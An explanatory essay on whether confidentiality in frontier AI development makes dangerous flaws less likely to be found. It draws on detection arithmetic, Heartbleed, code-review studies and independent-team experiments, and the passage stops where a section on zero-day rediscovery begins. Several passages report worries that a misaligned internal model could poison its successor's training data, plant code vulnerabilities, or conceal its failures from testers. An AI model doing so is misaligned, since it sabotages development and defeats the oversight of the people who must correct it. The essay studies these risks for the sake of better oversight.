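# Does secrecy in frontier AI development reduce the chance that dangerous flaws are caught?

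## The question and how detection can be measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. The few companies that build them keep much about them confidential, including how they were trained, what they can do, how they behaved in tests, and what went wrong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in late November that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal deployment only, meaning use for the company's own work.

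Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous tools from people who would misuse them. It also leaves fewer people able to notice flaws. A flaw here means a property of a system or plan that can cause serious harm and that its makers did not intend or do not know about. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It is a separate question whether keeping a model internal makes it less safe because fewer people examine it. Software engineers, cipher designers and managers of secret government projects faced this question before AI companies did.

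### What a company can keep secret

A company can keep at least five things to itself, and it can give up one while holding on to the rest.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Outsiders without them have at most black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights or the model's internal activity, and so look for flaws that ordinary use might never trigger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats published weights as a form of oversight because they let outsiders find exploitable software flaws that a closed release keeps from them. Secret weights mostly shut out academics and independent specialists.

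When training methods are secret, a user may see a model cheat on a task but be unable to learn which reward led it to cheat, or whether the next model will inherit the behavior. Inheritance is a concern now that companies use models to build models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned internal model could poison its successor's training data or plant vulnerabilities in code. They want companies to disclose what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews.

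Hiding a capability's existence prevents nearly everyone, including regulators, from examining it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models don't generate the user reports, academic analysis, press coverage and competitor scrutiny that released models do. A regulator therefore cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what they can do. The internal version may also be riskier, because companies often run "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, and may give them access to private code that no customer's chatbot would have.

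A company may also misread its own test results. Scientists who were not involved in the tests are best placed to catch the mistake, but they need the method and the scores to do it. Charnock and colleagues say these scientists would need to know how the company tried to defeat its own safeguards, how the model scores on tests of whether it can tell that it is being evaluated, and roughly how many employees can use it.

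Secrecy about incidents hurts other companies most, since a competitor may be running a system with the same weakness. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents as of September 2026, though it was working on one.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy in his essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task.

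He guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. He expects company leaders to lengthen that delay as they near AGI, because they will fear public backlash, a forced shutdown, and rivals who race harder once they know. He also expects tighter security to limit knowledge of the newest system to a few teams in an internal silo, plus leadership and security staff. That would leave "a few dozen people" to make the system trustworthy and to judge whether they have succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. This group would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak.

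The next premise is specific to AI. A model is aligned when its goals match the ones its makers intended, and some failures of alignment lead the model to stop people from noticing them. Once systems are more capable than their makers and have broad permissions, one such failure can be catastrophic. Kokotajlo concludes that secret development would most likely produce a misaligned superhuman system that the small group believes is aligned. He argues that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to bear on the safety arguments and the models themselves.

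The opposing argument is that anything that helps a reviewer can also help a thief or a rival. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that even his milder disclosures would point competitors to the right research and speed them up.

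Kokotajlo once held a version of that view. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals race about as hard as they can regardless, though he says he is not confident. He does not ask companies to publish weights.

His forecast has since held up better on public access than on secrecy. Cleo Nardo (2026) wrote in *Model access for third-parties* that by late June 2026 the public could not buy access to the most powerful internal models at any price, and expected public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. But outsiders knew these models existed, even though they could not examine them. Anthropic published detailed test scores for its Mythos model before releasing it, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

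The figure of 10 to 1,000 is a guess with no calculation behind it. It also measures effort, while the question is about the chance that someone in the larger crowd sees what the siloed team missed. Converting effort into that chance is partly arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of detection

Call anyone, person or AI, who examines a system in a way that could reveal a flaw a reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has probability p of finding a particular flaw, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss tells nothing about the next one's, then all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one finds it with probability

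1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one reviewer in fifty would spot a flaw (p = 0.02), five reviewers find it about 10% of the time, 50 about 64%, and 500 almost always.

In Kokotajlo's comparison, the benefit of adding people depends on p, each person's chance of catching the flaw. If his few dozen people are 30 and p = 0.02, they have a 45% chance of catching it. Ten times as many people have a 99.8% chance, and adding more beyond that adds almost nothing. For a much more obscure flaw, with p = 0.0001, 30 people have a 0.3% chance and 300 have only 3%, while 30,000 have 95%. The case for letting in thousands of people rather than hundreds therefore depends on how obscure the worst flaws are, which nobody knows beforehand.

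Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula closely to 11 studies in which test users or evaluators exposed problems in software interfaces. On average, one person had a 31% chance of revealing a given problem, with a range from 12% to 58% across the studies. At 31%, five people would find 84% of the problems. Interface problems are relatively easy to find, though, because they disrupt ordinary use. A fault that a model conceals should be much harder to find, but the 0.02 above is only an illustration.

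The same data partly support small expert groups. In a telephone banking system, non-specialists each found 22% of the problems on average, usability specialists 41%, and people expert in both usability and that type of interface 60%. By the formula, about four non-specialists would match one of these double experts. A company's own engineers know its model better than anyone outside does, so a closed team of them is better at finding flaws than its size suggests.

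A silo cannot easily supply reviewers who miss different flaws. A shared blind spot is a flaw that a whole group of reviewers misses because they have the same training, tools, access or incentives. If 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone in the group, and each reviewer has the usual 2% chance of finding each of the others, the share found by n reviewers is 0.7 × (1 − 0.98^n). Fifty reviewers would find about 45% of all flaws, compared with 64% if there were no shared blind spots, and adding more reviewers could not raise the share above 70%.

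Now suppose the same reviewers are split into two equal groups with different backgrounds. Each group is still blind to 30% of flaws, but a flaw that the first group can't see is no more likely than any other flaw to be hidden from the second.

| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | One group, blind to 30% | Two groups, each blind to its own 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 45% | 48% |
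| 500 | nearly 100% | 70% | 91% |

Diversity among reviewers raises the detection rate by 21 percentage points when there are 500 of them, but it makes almost no difference with ten, who are too few to find even the flaws they could see. A closed team of a few dozen people therefore needs more reviewers before it needs more varied ones. Experiments are needed to establish how common shared blind spots are in practice.

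The formula uses independence in the statistical sense, which having separate employers does not guarantee. Two outside firms may miss the same flaws if they run the same standard tests, and teams within one company may miss different flaws if they don't share their findings. Nielsen and Landauer saw signs of a small positive correlation even among people who worked separately.

Correlation also leads reviewers to underestimate how much they have missed. Nielsen and Landauer show how to estimate the total number of problems from the overlap between two people's lists. If each person finds 10 problems and together they find 18, their lists overlap little and the estimated total is 50, with 32 still to find. If together they find only 12, the estimated total is about 12 or 13, and the search looks finished. But the lists of two people who think alike will also overlap heavily, so a closed group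 with a shared blind spot can mistake its agreement for proof that nothing is left.

Kokotajlo's own view of testing complicates his argument. In July 2026 he said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a large class of catastrophic failures cannot be caught just by testing for them, because a capable misaligned model would conceal them. If so, p may be close to zero for insiders and outsiders alike, and multiplying it by a thousand can still leave it very small. More brainpower would then help mainly by producing new detection methods, a slower and less certain benefit than the multiplication suggests.

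### From noticing to fixing

Reviewers also need access to the part of the system where a flaw lies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk now depends on how a company uses and supervises its models internally. People who can only send prompts to a model cannot find a gap in the company's monitoring software, however many of them try. Access can also be partial. Nardo lists models that the company never releases, models that outsiders receive late, safeguards that bind outsiders but not staff, prices and usage limits, and the lack of tools for further training.

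People can encounter a flaw without recognising it. In a usability test, the user has to run into the problem and the experimenter has to realise that it happened. Similarly, when a model produces an odd line of output, someone has to recognise it as a sign of a problem.

After that, somebody has to report the flaw, somebody with authority has to believe the report, and somebody has to fix the flaw. Confidentiality can hold up reports. In a comment under Nardo's essay, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, guessed at how METR would respond if a company denied it access it needed to an unannounced model. METR would usually complain to the company and wait for the release before saying so in public, but would go to the government if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe. People with authority may also not believe a report because they have no neutral expert to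 consult. The AI Futures Project argues in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* that officials who may consult only people with access to the latest information end up asking employees of the companies they are supposed to regulate.

If reporting, belief and repair each have an 80% chance of success, about half of the flaws that reviewers find get fixed. With p = 0.02 and no blind spot, increasing the number of reviewers from 50 to 500 then raises the share of all flaws fixed from 33% to 51%, and adding more reviewers cannot raise it further.

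Openness may also change those later odds. Kwon and Casper note that companies often respond once a problem is visible to the public, and purely internal systems lack that pressure. But openness can also have the opposite effect. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which favours publishing nearly all AI research, acknowledges that companies unable to hide embarrassing results might stop running the studies that produce them.

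No historical case yields p directly, because flaws that nobody found leave no record. The time a flaw lay open to reviewers before one of them noticed it is the nearest substitute. The questions to put to each case are these:

- Who could look at the system, and how many of them were there?
- What could they see of it?
- How independent were they of one another and of its makers?
- Who found the flaw?
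- How long did it take?
- What did anyone do about it?

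## Heartbleed and the claim that many reviewers find every bug

Anyone may read open-source software's source code, the text that its programmers write, and propose changes. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond argued that this openness is why open-source software works so well. He had watched Linus Torvalds build the operating system Linux with many volunteers. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he stated what he called Linus's law.

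The claim is best known in its short form, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the formal version, if enough people test a program and help to develop it, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone."

The formal version is a weaker claim, since it covers only *almost* every problem. It also requires more, because it counts people who actually run the program and work on it, while the short version is easily read as counting everyone with permission to look. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) pointed out that the formal version isn't limited to open source. A company that sells closed software to millions of customers also has many testers.

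Raymond thought the law worked because more users put a program to more uses, and each brings different tools and habits of thought. A bug that baffles the program's author may therefore be easy for somebody else. Torvalds corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge."

Raymond's evidence was Linux. He argued that if the law were false, a system edited by so many people should have collapsed under undiscovered bugs, yet it ran for months or years without stopping. That is evidence about bugs that stop a machine, but a vulnerability, meaning a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, may never cause problems in ordinary use. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project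 behind Google's Chrome browser. The two were only weakly associated, and the files with the highest density of bugs were not those with the highest density of vulnerabilities, so a crowd can be good at finding bugs and still miss vulnerabilities.

### What happened in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between computers, and by 2012 much of the web relied on it. That March, its developers released a version with a new "heartbeat" function, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back.

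OpenSSL did not compare a message's stated length with its real length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back that byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. The returned data might include a user's password or the server's private encryption key, and the attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. The flaw became known as Heartbleed. According to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, it affected about 18% of websites that used encrypted connections.

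One OpenSSL developer reviewed the new code before release and did not notice the missing check. Nobody reported it for two years. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently within weeks of each other. Mehta was reading OpenSSL's code line by line because flaws in similar encryption software had made him curious. The Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that sends unusual messages to programs and examines the replies. OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April, almost 25 months after it had released the flawed code. The fix was a few lines that discard any heartbeat whose stated length is too long.

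Mehta needed the source code to find Heartbleed, but Codenomicon used a method that also works on closed software, so it could have found the flaw even if the code had been secret. The flaw also went unreported for two years while the code was public. Criminals and intelligence agencies could read the code too, and nobody knows who else found the flaw in that time, because an attack left no trace in ordinary server logs.

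### Why the right to look did not produce looking

Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, wrote after the disclosure that only one person worked on the project full time and that donations typically came to about $2,000 a year. Companies worth billions used the library and left its upkeep to a handful of people, most of whom had other jobs. Jim Zemlin, executive director of the Linux Foundation, said in February 2015 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" in the cases of serious flaws then turning up in open-source code (Internet News, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, 2015).

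In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, written about a decade before Heartbleed came to light, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson listed several reasons why reviewers might not look. He observed that volunteers generally want to fix failures that irritate them. Heartbleed did not irritate anyone. Security failures also often occur in the boring parts of a product, such as the code that handles errors, and Anderson suspected that these parts fall to the programmers with the least status. He also drew on work by the economist Hal Varian. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, each participant contributes less than would be best for the group, because they benefit from the others' work either way.

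In the detection formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, n was the number of people who read or tested that piece of OpenSSL's code with security in mind, not everyone who could read it. For two years, that number may have been close to one. The same correction applies to any estimate of what outsiders would catch if an AI company opened its models to them. Funding can raise n, as can wider access. Within weeks of the disclosure, large technology companies pledged several million dollars through the Linux Foundation for neglected projects, and OpenSSL could soon pay more full-time developers.

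Heartbleed was unusually harmful, but other open-source flaws have also gone unnoticed. In *When a patch goes bad* (2013), Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache HTTP server, an open-source program that delivers web pages, to the 124 changes that introduced them over 17 years. On average, these changes were more than twice as large as other changes, and a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability when its author was new to that code. They concluded that vulnerable open-source code can go unnoticed for years.

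### Counting authors and counting reviewers

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams made the best-known statistical test of Linus's law in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). They used the change logs of Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to count how many developers had changed each file, and then checked which files had vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to be vulnerable as the rest. A year later they extended the analysis to the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as the rest.

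Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) covers 16 months of Linux development, during which 557 developers changed 10,454 files, 284 of which were vulnerable. Of the files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others. But only 9.5% of the vulnerable files had nine or more developers.

These figures are weaker evidence against Linus's law than they seem, because they count the people who wrote the code. Each of them added or altered code, and every change is another chance to make a mistake. Vulnerable Linux files had undergone 14.2 changes on average, and the others 4.0. The finding suggests a risk in having too many people change the same code, but it doesn't show what happens when more people review it. Meneely could also count only known vulnerabilities. If frequently changed files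 attract more people looking for flaws, they will have more known flaws even if they have no more flaws in total.

One of Meneely's results supports Raymond. Files were more likely to be vulnerable when otherwise largely separate groups of developers had all worked on them. Meneely took this as a reason to bring such groups into contact. The size of a team may matter less than how suddenly it grows. In *Does adding manpower also affect quality?*, Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011) followed a large Cisco networking product for five years and found that steady team growth preceded better quality, while accelerating growth preceded worse quality.

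*An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and colleagues, 2014) examined Chromium, whose developers normally review one another's changes before accepting them. The data covered 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that reviewers had missed and that were discovered after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were *more* likely to be vulnerable, even after an adjustment for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

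The first of these results is hard to interpret because it is only a correlation. Developers may call in extra reviewers for code they already consider risky, or each reviewer may read less carefully because others are reading too. The result on experience has a simpler explanation, which is that a reviewer who has seen vulnerabilities before has a higher p.

General experience is no substitute for that. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in a related project, Chromium OS, that had caught a vulnerability with reviews that had missed one. Given one review of each kind, its statistical model, which used 18 attributes of each review, could tell which was which 91% of the time. The more reviewing a developer had done, the more likely they were to miss the vulnerability. Practice may make people faster and less suspicious, or projects may give the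 hardest changes to their most experienced reviewers. Reviewers also missed more when a change touched many files, and when it did something other than fix a bug, like the change that introduced Heartbleed, which added a new feature.

### People who differ and machines that do not

Reviewers who never write the code are easier to study in bug bounties, which are rewards that software owners pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 public bounty programmes on the website HackerOne. They found that the number of bugs discovered rises roughly as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, so twice as many researchers find about 2.14 times as many bugs.

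This is the strongest support for Linus's law among these measurements, though some of that support may come from how the data were compiled. HackerOne's public records list rewards, so people who searched and found nothing probably do not appear in them. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the total number of bugs is bound to rise with the number of people. Popular programmes may also have more bugs to find.

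Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher discovers only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Once researchers have found the bugs their particular skills can reach, the next one takes much more work. Rewards rise for later bugs, but not fast enough to make up for the falling chance of finding one, so researchers move on to newly launched programmes. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to recruit people who have never looked at the software rather than hold on to those who have done best. The same reasoning is an argument against an AI company relying on the same few trusted testers every time, although each new model will also give those testers something new to find.

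Fuzzing is the opposite case, in which the reviewers do not differ at all. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of varied inputs and records which ones crash it. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs. They estimated the effect of adding machines by running the fuzzers for a set time and rescaling the results, assuming that twice as many machines would try twice as many inputs.

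With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time may require doubling the machines again. Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google runs a fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug.

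This is good news for a rich defender who searches first, but it also means that a defender gains little by adding copies of a tool that has stopped finding bugs. In *Advantages of open source processes for reliability*, Bosio, Littlewood and colleagues (2002) noted that Linus's law must fail if all the reviewers have the same blind spots. They also proved that varied testers always do better than identical ones, given the same total effort and the same average skill at each fault. Suppose one tester triggers a certain fault in 60% of attempts and another never does. After three attempts each, there is a 6% chance that both have missed it. Two identical testers who each trigger it in 30% of attempts have a 12% chance of missing it after three attempts each. Real groups also differ in skill and effort, as Bosio and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't establish which of two actual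 teams is better.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Attackers can read published code too. In 2002, Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

The proof begins with how testing improves software. Suppose bug i causes a failure at rate E_i per test, so that it has a probability of e^(−E_i·t) of remaining undiscovered after t tests. Testers find the most obvious bugs early and remove them, and the bugs that remain are ever harder to trigger. In a large system with many bugs, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is then approximately

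E ≈ K/t,

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes a failure ten times rarer.

This formula also explains why Böhme and Falk found, years later, that testers find the same number of new bugs each time they double their effort. If testers find bugs at the rate K/t, they find K × ln 2 bugs between time t and time 2t, whatever t is.

Now suppose the owner hides the source code, and that this makes each bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. An attacker who arrives after the defenders have tested the open code faces a failure rate of only K/(λt), so secrecy seems to have made the system λ times safer. But if the defenders also had to work without the source, their t tests were worth only t/λ. Put t/λ in place of t, and the attacker's chance becomes

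K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t,

exactly what it was for the open system. The attacker searches more slowly, but the defenders have left more for them to find.

Anderson allows for the fact that a company's own staff can see its source code. A few dozen insiders test the code for some months, and then perhaps tens of thousands of outside users test the product without the source. Even if λ were 100, he argues, the outsiders' far greater effort would soon outweigh the insiders' contribution. An AI model that a company deploys only internally never reaches this second stage, where Anderson expected most of the testing to happen.

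Anderson did not think open and closed systems are equal in practice, and he wanted to identify the assumptions that decide which is better. He named four: bugs are numerous enough for statistics to apply, they are independent of one another, testers find them at random, and someone fixes them as soon as they are found.

Discoveries of flaws are not independent when one leads to many more. For about 20 years, banks protected cash card PINs with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had delayed the attacks, but it had also kept away reviewers who might have found the weaknesses before banks relied so heavily on the processors.

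Testing is also neither random nor equally vigorous on both sides. Hostile testers are much more effective, and evaluators paid by the vendor are often nowhere near as good as the competitors and students who attack a product after release. Attackers also have an advantage that openness does not remove. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove roughly 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the one the attacker found is only 0.1%.

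The assumption of instant repair is the most clearly wrong. By one count that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time someone reported them. His own group gave one vendor notice of a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing over which department was to blame. Customers also delay installing fixes for fear of breaking a working system, and at the time most attacks over networks exploited flaws for which a fix already existed. These delays lend some support to secrecy, since publishing a flaw helps attackers target everyone who has not yet installed the fix. But Anderson also found that vendors kept quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act, and he reported growing support for publishing flaws after a fixed period of notice.

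### AI reviewers and the shortage of fixes

AI has since removed much of the shortage of reviewers that let Heartbleed go unnoticed. A company can run a model over tedious error-handling code as easily as over more interesting code, and many now do. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

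The same report put the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much as before. A steady share is not reassuring if the total more than doubles, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities then more than doubles too.

Many copies of one model may all miss the same bugs, because they are more like Böhme and Falk's identical machines than like a crowd of bounty hunters.

The capacity to fix bugs is now scarcer than the capacity to find them. Anthropic keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), reported a critical analysis by VulnCheck, which counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Some of the reports are no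 doubt recent, and the list may lag behind the repairs, but the gap is so wide that slow updates probably don't explain all of it.

Torvalds's remark that finding a problem is the bigger challenge no longer holds for much of this software. Bosio and colleagues had already noted that their model left out the shortage of people to fix bugs. When many reports arrive at once, they wrote, those people may have to abandon one bug to deal with another, so better reporting of some flaws can leave others open for longer. More reviewers can then make the software less secure for a while, particularly if attackers use similar AI models to find the same vulnerabilities before anyone repairs them.

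Money and staff make a large difference to how many reported flaws get fixed. In October 2026 alone, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Microsoft's source code is mostly closed, but it has thousands of engineers who can work on reports. A project with one full-time developer, as OpenSSL had in 2014, could not keep up with a fraction of that number, however many people or models were reading its code.

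## Experiments on whether independent teams miss the same errors

A project with enough people can assign several teams to the same task and keep them apart. The detection formula gives the chance that all of them miss a flaw, provided that teams working separately also make different mistakes. Software engineers tested that assumption in the 1980s, when aircraft and railways had begun to rely on it.

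N-version programming relied on independent teams making different errors. N teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. Comparing outputs is also a simple way to detect faults, since a disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected when they disagreed. But if both programs give the same wrong output, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

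### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any method and any textbook, but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

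Their hypothesis was that the programs fail independently. If program i fails on a share p_i of cases, the chance that none of the 27 fails on a given case is

P0 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_27),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P1 = P0 × [p_1/(1 − p_1) + … + p_27/(1 − p_27)].

Two or more should then fail together with probability 1 − P0 − P1.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If failures were independent, then at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 of the million cases, but this happened on 1,255. That excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

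The students had misunderstood the same things. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in pure mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one checked only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. A shared classroom does not explain the common faults, because those that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. An unclear specification does not explain them either, because Knight and Leveson had corrected it after an earlier experiment.

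About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and ordinary testing catch random slips more easily than misconceptions, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared ones. If that is right, independent reviewers will differ least in what they miss when a system has already passed its maker's routine tests.

### The dispute with the method's defenders

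Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the result. The critics said that the programmers were students without a common development standard, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small for programs to differ much. In the critics' own experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

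Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count. In their data, some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and programs often failed on the same input because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so its teams had less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's students had.

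A group led by NASA repeated the experiment, and its result is better evidence than either side's complaints about method. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, written by a process close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. One of the critics was a member of that group. Butler and Finelli, also from NASA, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

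The critics did have reason to defend the method. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while three programs voting together failed on only 0.004%, a reduction of about 94%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about 0.0001%. The actual rate was nearly 40 times higher.

### Several teams reading one document

N-fold inspection directly tests whether teams overlook the same errors in someone else's work, which is slightly different from whether they make the same errors themselves. Several small teams separately read the same requirements document, which sets out what a piece of software must do, and a moderator merges their lists of faults. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, give reasons for not holding one large meeting instead: some people leave the work to others, some go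 along with the majority, and some keep quiet about a point that might look stupid.

In the pilot study in *N-Fold inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990), researchers put 99 faults into a 22-page document for a railway control system and gave teams of three computing students six hours to find them. *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) confirmed the results with nine teams. In that study, each team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%, according to *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi).

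Nine teams together found 78% of the faults, more than twice as many as one team found. If every fault had been equally hard to find and the teams had been independent, they would have found 98%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which teams looked for 18 faults planted in a two-page document for a costume shop. In one run with seven teams, no fault was found by every team, and most were found by fewer than half. The teams' findings overlapped little, which is why extra teams were useful. But all seven missed the same three faults. A second run with twice as much time gave roughly the same results, so the misses were not just due to a lack of time.

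Kantorowitz and colleagues used these curves to estimate what share of the faults an unlimited number of teams would find. The estimate was about 80% for final-year students and 60% for first-year students. All the teams would miss the rest, and more training reduced that share. But both estimates are extrapolated from fewer than ten teams, and the planted faults may have been easier or harder to see than natural ones.

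Results from professionals at work were less encouraging. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly varied the number of reviewers and teams in 88 inspections of a real product at Lucent Technologies. Using four reviewers instead of one, or two teams instead of one, did not significantly change the number of defects found per thousand lines, though some arrangements took much longer. This measure is rough because the true number of defects was unknown, and the experiment did not test more than two teams. All the regular reviewers came from a pool of 11 developers with similar backgrounds. The result suggests that a second team of similar people may add too little to notice.

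### Why separate teams can add much and still share blind spots

Both results follow from the fact that some faults are harder to find than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the consequences. Let a(i) be the chance that one method of review misses fault i, and b(i) the chance that another method misses it. Even if the two reviews never influence each other, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

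average of a(i) × average of b(i) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one method to find also tend to be hard for the other. When a single method is repeated, a and b are identical, so the covariance becomes the variance of a, which is never negative. Assuming that repetitions are independent therefore always overestimates the chance of finding a fault, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

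Suppose half of the faults are easy, and a team misses each of them 10% of the time. The other half are hard, and a team misses each of those 90% of the time. One team misses 50% of all faults on average. If two such teams work independently, 41% of faults get past both, more than the 25% found by multiplying their average miss rates. A fault that the first team misses is probably hard, so the second team will probably miss it too.

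If the second team instead uses a method that is good at finding the hard faults and bad at finding the easy ones, the two teams together miss only 9%, even though the second method is no better on average than the first. The covariance is now negative, so the pair does better than it would if the teams' misses were independent. Littlewood and colleagues thought this was easier to achieve in fault-finding than in writing several versions of a program.

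A secretive company can get part of that benefit by having one internal group test how a model behaves and another inspect its weights. But both groups share an employer and a deadline, which might lead them to dismiss the same warning. The theorem doesn't cover such incentives.

### How often two parties find the same vulnerability

Security researchers have measured how often different people find the same flaw outside the laboratory. They wanted to know how safely an intelligence agency can keep a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, for its own use. If someone else soon finds it too, the agency has left the public exposed by not reporting it.

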